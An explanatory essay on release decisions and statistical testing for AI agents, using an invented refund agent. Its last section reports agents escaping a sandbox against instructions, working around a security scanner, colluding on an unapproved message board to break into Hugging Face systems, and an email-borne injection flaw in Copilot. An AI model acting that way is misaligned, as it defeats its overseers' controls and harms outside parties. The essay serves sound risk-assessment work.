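# Whether to release an AI agent that has not been validated: test evidence, safety cases and signed risk acceptance

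## What is being decided, and what counts as validated

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats, without a person directing each step. Organisations use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. Somebody has to decide whether an agent may act on real people, money or systems, and often has to decide before anyone has shown how it behaves in the job. The organisation can hold the agent back until that evidence exists, or it can let a named person with the authority to do so accept the risk in writing and take responsibility for the outcome. People in defence, spaceflight, aviation, medicine and driverless cars have faced the same choice, some for decades.

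### The agent and its configuration

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into three parts in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government dated August 2026. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, turning its outputs into actions and feeding the results back as new inputs. It can include checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. The scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and other services. Software that puts a language model through a fixed sequence of steps has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

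Suppose a retailer has an AI agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a day. The retailer, the agent and all the figures are invented. The agent looks up each order, compares the request with the retailer's refund policy, and pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. It can pay up to £200 without anyone's approval. The example covers two kinds of failure. In a wrong refund, the agent pays money that the policy does not allow, at an average loss of £60. In a disclosure, it reveals one customer's data to another, and the retailer puts the cost of that at £5,000. A real retailer would also worry about wrongful refusals, but the example leaves them out to keep the sums short. Agents of this kind exist, and Reid and colleagues mention one at the broadcaster SiriusXM, a customer-service agent that has authority over refunds.

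The name of the model is a poor guide to how such an agent will behave. If the payment limit rises from £200 to £2,000, the model is the same, but the worst single mistake is ten times as large. If the agent can see the whole customer database instead of only the order under discussion, it can leak records it previously could not reach. Approval therefore has to apply to an exact configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data and setting of use. How large a change should reopen the decision is a matter of judgement. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes of wording among the known weaknesses of language models, so even a seemingly harmless rewording of an instruction could matter.

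A single commercial product can operate at very different levels of autonomy. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and placed each on a five-step scale of autonomy, from a user who directs every decision to a user who only watches. Businesses build their own agents on Breeze, a product of the software company HubSpot. While someone is designing a Breeze agent, it sits in the lower three steps, and its actions require approval by default. Once the business sets it to start automatically when a record changes, the agent can run in the background without approval, at the top of the scale. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies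 as well as from the model, and they warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance.

The setting of use can also change even if the retailer changes nothing. Reid and colleagues point out that a system built to deal with human customers becomes a different system when a customer sends their own AI agent. A refund agent tested on messages typed by people would then be reading claims written by another machine, perhaps hundreds of them.

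### Tested, validated, or in use somewhere else

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of validation from the quality standard ISO 9000:2015. To validate something is to confirm by objective evidence that it fulfils the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". For an agent, this means showing that a configuration behaves acceptably in its intended work, using evidence from conditions like those of use. This is possible only if somebody has written the requirements down. If the retailer has never said how many wrong refunds it would tolerate, no quantity of test results can validate the refund agent.

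"Tested" is a much weaker word. It means that someone ran the agent and recorded what happened, but doesn't specify which configuration they ran or on what. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. A single successful demonstration is evidence only of capability. They also cite two findings about disclosure. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases when summarising meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. Yang and colleagues found that models get substantially worse at withholding information over long interactions, so tests with a single exchange probably understate the problem. Neither result gives a leak rate for the refund agent, which does a different job and could keep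 each customer's conversation separate. But they suggest that the retailer would learn little about disclosures from a test built from short, tidy exchanges with one customer at a time.

The vendor also says that other companies already use the agent without known trouble. Those companies run other configurations, with their own policies, permissions and customers, and they may have had trouble that never became known. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases record harms only once they are public, and that organisations worried about their reputation keep failures they find internally out of sight. Disclosures are especially easy to miss, since a customer who receives a stranger's address may just delete the message. A year of use elsewhere is not evidence by itself, but it might go a long way towards validation if another retailer ran a nearly identical configuration and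 somebody checked a proper sample of the conversations.

All three kinds of information are part of the pre-deployment evidence, which is everything known about an agent's behaviour before it acts on real people, money or systems. The approval form should not present one kind as another.

Even a validated agent will fail sometimes. Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place, and safety standards express risk as a combination of how severe a harm is and how likely, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. For the refund agent the sum is short. Write *w* for the share of requests that end in a wrong refund and *d* for the share that end in a disclosure. Then

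expected loss per day = 2,000 × (£60 × *w* + £5,000 × *d*).

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100 ends in a wrong refund and one in 10,000 ends in a disclosure. There would be 20 wrong refunds a day, costing £1,200, and one disclosure every five days, costing an average of £1,000 a day. Disclosures would do nearly as much financial damage despite being a hundred times rarer, but someone who watched the agent handle 300 requests would very likely see at least one wrong refund and no disclosures.

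### Why ordinary approval stalls

Most large organisations already have people who assess new systems before they go live. According to Reid and colleagues, the usual method requires an assessment of each new activity, with its scope fully listed in advance. This does not work for an agent with a broad remit, because the assessor has to sign for a system whose possible activities are, by design, impossible to list, and which may behave differently on two runs of the same task. Many assessors decline to authorise behaviour they can neither characterise nor guarantee, and Reid and colleagues write that many agents never get past the experimental stage as a result.

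They give no count of stalled projects to support that claim. Their view of the market comes from consulting a selection of people in marketplaces, insurance, financial services and start-ups, so it is informed testimony more than measurement. The claim does fit what they saw going live by mid-2026. Agents used inside organisations mostly did work that a person could review or a program could check, such as writing code. Customer-facing agents had tight scopes and strict guardrails, and some followed a handbook of standard procedures and refused to answer when they found no source to rely on.

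The usual solution is to limit what the agent can do until it fits the form. The retailer might let its agent pay at most £20, and only when the courier has confirmed that a parcel is lost. An assessor could then describe nearly everything the agent might do, but the agent would be less useful because most of the 2,000 requests would go back to staff.

The refund agent is already fairly narrow, but its short list of permitted actions does not remove the difficulty. Although it can only pay, refuse or pass to staff, the messages customers will send and the sequences of look-ups and replies the agent will produce in response cannot easily be written down in advance. An assessor can limit the size of a single payment without being able to say much about how often the agent will make the wrong one.

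Reid and colleagues raise, as open questions, two ways assessment could adapt. One is to approve each plan the agent produces without giving the agent general approval. At the refund agent's volume, one minute of checking per plan would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day, and the same report describes how reviewers who face repeated approval requests start approving by reflex. The other is to treat the agent like an apprentice and let evidence of its fitness build up over time. That sounds more promising for refunds, but an employer can discipline an apprentice. Because an AI system cannot face sanctions or answer for what it does, as Reid and colleagues concede, a person has to answer for it.

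### How much evidence is on public view

An assessor who looks for evidence from the vendor will often find little. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources for information on 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Several of their counts bear directly on the approval decision. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a system and reports how it evaluated it.)

| Finding in the public record | Agents, out of 30 |
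|---|---|
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent mentions only two such cards, but its findings and discussion both name four.) The two groups for third-party testing contain 23 and 3 agents, which leaves four agents in neither. Breeze may be an intermediate case, since HubSpot reports that an outside firm carried out a penetration test (a simulated break-in) but gives no method or results.

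The blanks are also concentrated in the safety fields. The index has eight of these for each agent, 240 in all, and 135 (56%) are empty. The authors found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields overall, so only about 8% of the fields outside safety are blank. Developers can evidently document their agents when they want to. Products for building business agents, the kind a retailer would probably buy, did worst, with 66% of their safety fields empty.

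None of this shows that the missing tests were never run. The index involved no new testing. In its entries, "None found" means that no public information was found, while "None" means that the absence was confirmed. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 agents drew substantive comments. A vendor may well show a paying customer results that it keeps off its website. The index also excludes agents built for one domain, such as a dedicated refund agent, and doesn't cover products released since. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do and little about safety. The two editions used different rules for inclusion, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure is improving.

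The retailer should ask what the vendor's evidence covers. If it covers the model, but the retailer is worried about a payment tool connected to a customer database, the retailer will probably have to produce evidence about that connected tool itself.

### The four choices

With a configuration on the table and incomplete evidence about it, the organisation can do one of four things.

- Refuse. The agent does not go live, and the existing process carries on, along with whatever mistakes the staff already make.
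- Test further. The decision waits while someone gathers evidence that could change it.
- Release within limits. The agent does real work, but the organisation restricts its users, permissions, volume or time so that evidence comes in at a bounded cost.
- Accept the risk and release. A person with the authority to do so, the accepting official, records a decision to proceed with a stated residual risk.

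These are fairly close to the standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, in which an organisation compares the risk it has analysed with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is acceptable, the organisation may release the product, all at once or gradually. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. If the risk stays unacceptable, it halts the release or withdraws the product.

In practice, these options overlap. A limited release includes a small risk acceptance, because somebody has agreed to let the first hundred customers deal with an unproven agent. Further testing is a separate option only if some possible result would change the decision. Otherwise it just delays a release or refusal that has in effect already been decided. Agents can also go live without anyone having decided to release them. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that the companies building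 the most advanced AI may largely lack internal rules for when to start using a new system in-house.

Refusing to release the agent also has drawbacks. NIST advises basing a decision to deploy on the relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context, and the context includes the process that the agent would replace. If one in 50 refunds paid by the retailer's staff is wrong, an agent that gets one in 100 wrong is an improvement on that measure, though it may have other faults.

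### Evidence first, or a signature

People who want evidence first can point out that the refund agent will leak data as often after the official signs as before. Ziosi and colleagues, writing about safety, exclude acceptance from their list of mitigations because it does not itself reduce harm. An official who has no estimate of the leak rate also cannot state the residual risk, and stating it is the purpose of the acceptance. The person signing is rarely the person exposed. The retailer loses the £60, but the customer whose details reach a stranger had no part in the decision.

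Running an agent at scale adds to the worry. Human staff make different mistakes from one another, and coworkers catch some of them. Reid and colleagues observe that many running copies of one agent share the same flaw, so their errors are correlated and happen at machine speed. If the refund agent misreads one clause of the policy, it can misread it in every request that day. The £200 limit caps each payment but not the total, so 2,000 payments at the limit would come to £400,000.

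Defenders of signed acceptance can reasonably reply that an assessor can always ask for more evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe organisations that must act when robustness tests offer only partial assurance, and they think guidance on how to do so is lacking. For systems in which several agents interact, Reid and colleagues report a wide gap between what testers can evaluate beforehand and what happens in deployment. An assessor who insists on proof is therefore refusing release without having to defend that decision. Reid and colleagues allow that an organisation might tolerate a higher failure rate and accept the risk with fewer controls where the potential harm is minor.

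Somebody bears the residual risk of every release, whether or not anyone signs for it, but a signature at least records who decided. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person to answer for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of safety, because it cannot rule out risks that nobody thought of. A short risk acceptance that states what is unknown could therefore serve the organisation better than a long safety case that obscures it.

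Which side is right depends on the failure in question: how much harm it does, who bears that harm, whether anyone can undo it, and how hard it would be to learn its rate before release. The refund agent's two failures, wrong refunds and disclosures, differ on nearly all of these. Wrong refunds cost the retailer its own money, can be found by checking a sample of payments against the policy, and are tolerable even in the worst case if the retailer sets a daily limit. A manager could reasonably sign for them after a modest trial. Disclosures are rare and hard to notice, they harm customers, and no one can undo them. Signing for them without evidence of how often they happen would be much harder to defend, even though the agent, the configuration and the release date are the same.

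## How many tests it takes to support a claimed failure rate

Suppose the retailer wants to claim that its refund agent discloses one customer's data to another in no more than one request in 100,000, or one disclosure every 50 days. The vendor has run the agent on 5,000 realistic requests and found no disclosures, but supporting the claim takes about 60 times as many trials.

### The limit from a clean run

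Let *p* be the chance that the agent discloses data on any one request. It handles one request cleanly with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, it handles *n* of them cleanly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *p* or *n* grows. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* trials would come out clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

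Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

upper limit ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians know this as the rule of three. Anyone who wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6.

To support a rate of one in 100,000, the retailer needs 3/*n* to be 1/100,000, so *n* is 300,000, the number of requests it receives in 150 days. The vendor's 5,000 clean trials give a limit of 6 in 10,000, or up to 1.2 disclosures a day, at a cost of £6,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't rule out any rate below that limit.

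| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Disclosures a day at that limit | Chance that an agent leaking once in 10,000 gets through cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 61% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | practically nil |

An agent that leaks once in 10,000 requests leaks ten times as often as the retailer claims, but it would still pass the vendor's test more than half the time.

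The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above the limit, a run of that many tests without a failure happens less than 5% of the time. The probability that the agent is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the retailer believed before the test.

### When some trials fail

If failures are rare, the number of failures in *n* trials closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For a given number of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still a fixed number divided by *n*, but that fixed number is larger when there are more failures.

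| Disclosures seen | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050,000 |

A test can therefore support the claim despite one disclosure, but it has to be more than 50% longer. The retailer has to choose the length before it starts. If it plans for 300,000 trials, sees one disclosure and then extends to 470,000, it gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent that leaks at a rate of exactly one in 100,000 would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, not the 5% the retailer assumes.

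Wrong refunds are much easier to measure because they are common. If the agent makes 20 in 2,000 trials, which is one day's worth of requests, the observed rate is 1% and the upper limit is about 1.45%. Wrong refunds would then cost an estimated £1,200 a day, or about £1,740 at the upper limit.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula applies to independent trials, and testers usually have fewer of those than runs. The vendor may have written 500 different requests and run each ten times. Repeats are useful because an agent can behave differently on two runs of the same request. But if a disclosure depends mostly on what the customer asked, all ten runs will tend to give the same result. In the worst case, the vendor has only 500 independent trials, and the limit rises to 12 disclosures a day.

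The trials also have to resemble the requests that real customers send. If most leaks happen in households that share an account, and the vendor left those households out, running more of the same trials won't reveal those leaks.

The number of tests needed also depends on how many failures the checker detects. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations. A checker that reads only the final replies will miss those failures. If the checker catches a share *s* of disclosures, *n* trials with no detected disclosures support an upper limit of 3/(*s* × *n*) on the disclosure rate, so a checker that misses half of the disclosures doubles the number of trials needed. An independent test of the checker would have to establish *s*.

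Changing the agent's configuration largely resets the count of tests that support a claimed failure rate. Suppose the vendor finds a disclosure, rewrites an instruction to prevent it and reruns the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined this problem for conventional programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A fix can introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the original by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Gaining confidence in a fix to the refund agent is no easier, because nobody can read a rewritten instruction and list everything it will change.

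Retesting an unchanged agent is worse. An agent that leaks once in 10,000 requests has a 61% chance of a clean run of 5,000. Its chance of at least one clean run is 85% over two attempts and 94% over three. A vendor may report only the clean run without lying. The retailer should ask for the results of every run of the configuration and add them up. If two runs of 5,000 produce one leak between them, the limit is about 4.7 in 10,000, only slightly better than the limit from the clean run alone.

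Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Practitioners set acceptable failure thresholds project by project. Huo and colleagues also cite research that found only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, privacy, performance and similar requirements. A vendor's test suite may therefore be large and still contain very few trials that could have revealed a disclosure.

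### Planes, reactors and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did this calculation for software that controls aircraft and other life-critical systems. Their example was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. A test that stops at the first failure gives a very rough estimate, so a convincing estimate would take even longer.

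Many developers hoped to do better by tracking how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Waiting for the last of these to cause a failure would take 340,000 years.

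Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns at much more modest levels of reliability. In data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testing finds the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

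In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating driverless cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Driving that far would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. According to the news article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the report found that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. By the same method, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

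Testers can partly get round this by counting an event that happens more often than the failure itself. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to the RAND report posted on a safety engineers' mailing list, suggested counting crashes, which are far more common than deaths. Bishop read from the report's graph that a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as a human driver's. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still stop many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever was driving. But driverless cars might have a different mix of crashes, with more deaths in each hundred. For the refund agent, the retailer could count the times the agent opens a stranger's record, whether or not it passes anything on. The retailer would then need separate evidence of how often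 opening a record leads to a disclosure.

The retailer's claim is much easier to test than an aircraft manufacturer's. At about 83 requests an hour, one disclosure in 100,000 requests comes to roughly eight failures in 10,000 hours. That rate falls just inside the band Butler and Finelli call "moderate" reliability, and it is thousands of times less demanding than the level they thought nobody could demonstrate. They also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. The refund agent fits this exception fairly well, because hundreds of copies can work through test cases at the same time. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, uses an illustrative price of 15 cents per run of a customer-support agent. At that price, 300,000 runs would cost $45,000.

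Checking the results may take more work than producing them. A person who spent one minute on each transcript would need 5,000 hours to check 300,000 of them. Two decades after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test set-up and the method of judging each answer can be trusted. They also clarified that they had never proposed a fixed limit beyond which nobody could validate software, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though some readers had thought so. The limit, they wrote, depends on the system and on the evidence its developers can gather. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that demonstrating reliability numerically is possible in at least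 one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them.

### What earlier knowledge can add

The retailer seldom starts out knowing nothing, and it would be wasteful to ignore what it does know. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer begins with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. Their formula for someone who begins with a particular kind of complete ignorance is very simple. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *k* are also clean is

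*n*/(*n* + *k*).

They stated it for hours of operation, but it also applies to requests when failures are rare. After 5,000 clean trials, the retailer should expect only a 50% chance that the next 5,000 requests will pass without a disclosure. The chance is 71% for one day's 2,000 requests and about 8% for a month's 60,000. An observer who starts with this kind of ignorance can also read the rule of three as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*.

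A stronger prior belief works like extra trials. If the retailer's earlier knowledge is equivalent to *b* clean trials, *b* + *n* replaces *n* in the formula. To reach 300,000 with only 5,000 real trials, the retailer would need earlier knowledge equivalent to 295,000 clean trials, so it would be relying almost entirely on what it believed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about safety-critical software. For example, an observer who tests a program for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, must have believed roughly that before the test.

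Such a strong belief could come from a vendor's track record. If all *n* of a vendor's previous products met their target and the retailer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet its target at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine successes out of nine give 10/11, or 91%, which leaves a one-in-eleven chance that the next product will miss its target. Somebody must also have established that each of the nine really met its target, and the new product has to resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

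Data from another retailer is more direct. If that retailer runs a nearly identical configuration and has found no disclosures in 20,000 checked conversations, those conversations might count as up to 20,000 trials, less some discount for the differences. If counted in full and added to the vendor's 5,000, they would lower the limit fivefold to about 1.2 in 10,000, which is still twelve times the rate the retailer wants to claim.

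Engineering can do more. Suppose the retailer's own software lets the agent see only the order under discussion and clears its memory between customers. If those controls work, the agent has nothing to disclose. Suppose the retailer is 90% sure they work, and thinks the agent would otherwise leak once in 10,000 requests. The expected leak rate is then one in 100,000 before any testing. After 5,000 clean trials, the probability that the controls don't work falls only from 10% to about 6%. After 30,000, it is about 0.5%.

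This takes much less work than 300,000 trials, but the result depends almost entirely on the 90% figure. The retailer would need to justify that figure by inspecting the controls and trying to get round them. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a talk on safety claims of this kind, describes the costly analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong". I would give more weight to a control simple enough for an outsider to inspect than to one backed only by its designers' confidence.

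The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied to give a combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the agent leaks in one request in 1,000, and a second AI model that screens every reply misses one leak in 100. The retailer could establish each figure with a few thousand trials at most. If the failures are independent, a leak reaches a customer in one request in 100,000. But the second model may also struggle to catch the leaks that the agent fails to recognise. If it misses one in five of those, the real rate is one in 5,000, which is 20 times worse.

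Butler and Finelli warned against making the same assumption about separately written versions of a program that vote on the result. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The second model may still be worth having, but the retailer has to test it together with the agent.

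### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Bhardwaj's framework uses these calculations in a release gate, a set of criteria that a system must meet before it can proceed. The tester chooses a required success rate, runs the agent repeatedly on a scenario and computes a 95% interval for its true success rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

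In the paper's worked example, the required success rate is 85% and the agent's observed rate is 90% throughout. The lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes. Many organisations would have approved it after 50 runs.

The gate then releases the agent if every scenario passes and the tests have exercised enough of its tools and decision paths. A single failed scenario blocks the release. If a result is inconclusive or the tests have covered too little, a person decides. Bhardwaj chose review over automatic blocking because teams may reasonably accept an inconclusive result under human oversight.

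An inconclusive result can mean that the refund agent is good enough but needs more trials to show it. If the retailer will tolerate wrong refunds in up to 1.25% of requests, 20 wrong refunds in 2,000 trials is inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 0.65% to 1.54%. If the rate stays at 1% over 10,000 trials, the upper end falls to about 1.2% and the agent passes.

For disclosures, 5,000 clean trials are also inconclusive against a requirement of one in 100,000, and would still be inconclusive after another 5,000. Bhardwaj's interval is slightly stricter than the rule of three and would need about 384,000 clean trials for a pass. But a single disclosure in the first 5,000 would be enough for a fail under this interval, because an agent that met the requirement would have less than a 5% chance of producing any disclosures in that many trials. The more conservative interval that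 Bhardwaj keeps for formal proofs would still return inconclusive. A test of this size is worth running because it can quickly expose a bad agent, though it is too small to show that an agent meets the requirement.

The tool has limits as a check on a claimed failure rate. Each verdict applies to one scenario, so the retailer can't infer from a pass on "My payment failed" how the agent handles other requests. For routine software updates, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario. Even if all 30 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is 10%. Thirty runs also looks low for the tool's intended purpose, which is to detect when an update has made an agent worse. By the paper's formula for comparing two versions, detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 75% nine times in ten takes about 106 runs of each version. Bhardwaj both built and evaluated the tool, and most of the large savings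 the paper reports come from detecting changes in behaviour, which is a different task from measuring a rare failure.

Sequential testing, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough, saves runs without invalidating the statistics. In one of the paper's examples, it needs about 52 runs on average to clear an acceptable agent, compared with 109 for a fixed test. It helps little with disclosures, because each clean run adds almost no evidence when failures are this rare, and a good agent still needs hundreds of thousands of runs.

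Bhardwaj also allows a new test to start with evidence from an earlier version's trials. But the error rates hold only if the two versions are nearly alike, and the paper treats the risk from a mismatch as small only when the test carries over about 20 earlier trials or fewer. This is useful for frequent small updates, but the saving is negligible when a claim needs 300,000 trials.

The plan for an inconclusive verdict is best agreed before the test begins, including how many extra trials to run and who decides if those run out without a verdict. Otherwise a team under pressure may rerun the test until it passes, or the reviewer may approve the agent without enough evidence. For wrong refunds, the retailer might commit to 10,000 trials and accept the verdict. For disclosures, it could limit the data the agent can reach and test the controls that enforce the limit. It could also release the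 agent to so few customers that a leak rate of 6 in 10,000 would do little damage.

Or it could drop the claim of one in 100,000 and ask whether it would accept a weaker one. Littlewood and Strigini thought that lowering a requirement was legitimate, provided everyone treated it as an open decision about acceptable risk. The reviewer should then see the verdict together with the upper limit and its consequences: no disclosures in 5,000 trials, a rate that could be as high as 6 in 10,000, and a possible cost of £6,000 a day.

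## Why an agent can pass its tests and fail in use

Even if the refund agent gets through all 300,000 trials without a disclosure, its failure rate with real customers could be far higher than one in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the trials are realistic, the checker is reliable, and the agent behaves the same way under test as in use. In 2026, AI developers and government testers reported cases in which these assumptions did not hold. Most involved highly capable agents doing computer security work, but a retailer could run into milder forms of the same problems.

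### Tasks that outlast the test

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on its own for very long periods. The company gave some of its staff monitored access to the model, then paused access after the model did things that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's rules, which required entrants to submit results to a public website. To do so, it had to get out of its sandbox, the closed computer environment it was running in. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a way out after about an hour, so a test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded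 no escape. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the submitted method, and six later record entries cite it.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it oversteps its instructions with probability *q* at each step, and the steps are independent, it oversteps at least once in *m* steps with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. If *q* is one in 1,000, the probability is 2% over a 20-step test and 63% over a 1,000-step job. Real agents may do worse, because *q* can rise as the job goes on. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor early error can cascade into a serious one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing changes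 which tasks it can solve.

For the refund agent, a long task might be a dispute lasting several days, in which the customer adds photographs, quotes earlier replies and keeps arguing. A test made of single messages leaves out these disputes, even though Yang and colleagues' results suggest they carry the most risk of disclosure.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. In one session, a security scanner had blocked the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions, and the model had worked around the scanner. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more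 of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention since.

OpenAI was assessing its own work, and it published no counts. One of the misses it rated as low severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. Replays are also imperfect, since the model may not repeat the same action. But the original failures are fairly good evidence, because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing them. It found them because few people had access, somebody was watching, and it could withdraw the model. A retailer that switched its agent on for every customer and read no transcripts would have none of these advantages.

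### Agents that are safe alone but not together

On the day OpenAI published that report, its investigators connected the company's agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models had been taking a very difficult test of hacking skill earlier in July, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and some private data.

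The agents shared discoveries on an unapproved message board, divided up tasks and continued each other's work. OpenAI thinks this let them do far more than any one agent could have. Some abandoned their own tasks to look for things useful to the group. Once, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A test of the first agent alone might have counted the pause as a success.

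Task difficulty also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took riskier actions as they spent more effort. If every task in a test has a permitted solution, the test can't show what an agent does when there isn't one. The refund agent's test should therefore include insistent customers whose claims the policy does not cover and whose cases only staff can settle.

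This was an extreme setting, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident. Ordinary business agents can also fail together during routine work. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that screens refunds for fraud. The refund agent reads a convincing message and writes "customer verified" in the case notes. The fraud agent relies on that note and clears the case, so the refund agent pays. Each agent could pass its own test if the testers gave it accurate notes and verdicts.

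In system-level testing, testers run the connected agents together, with the permissions, memory and data they will have in use, and judge the resulting payment. This is feasible when one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents deal with other organisations' agents, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

System-level tests also need to include messages from outsiders. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A specially written email could have made Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw arose because Copilot connected a model to a mailbox and private files, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed it. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring how often an agent breaks its constraints during a task, as well as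 whether it finishes.

### Agents that recognise a test
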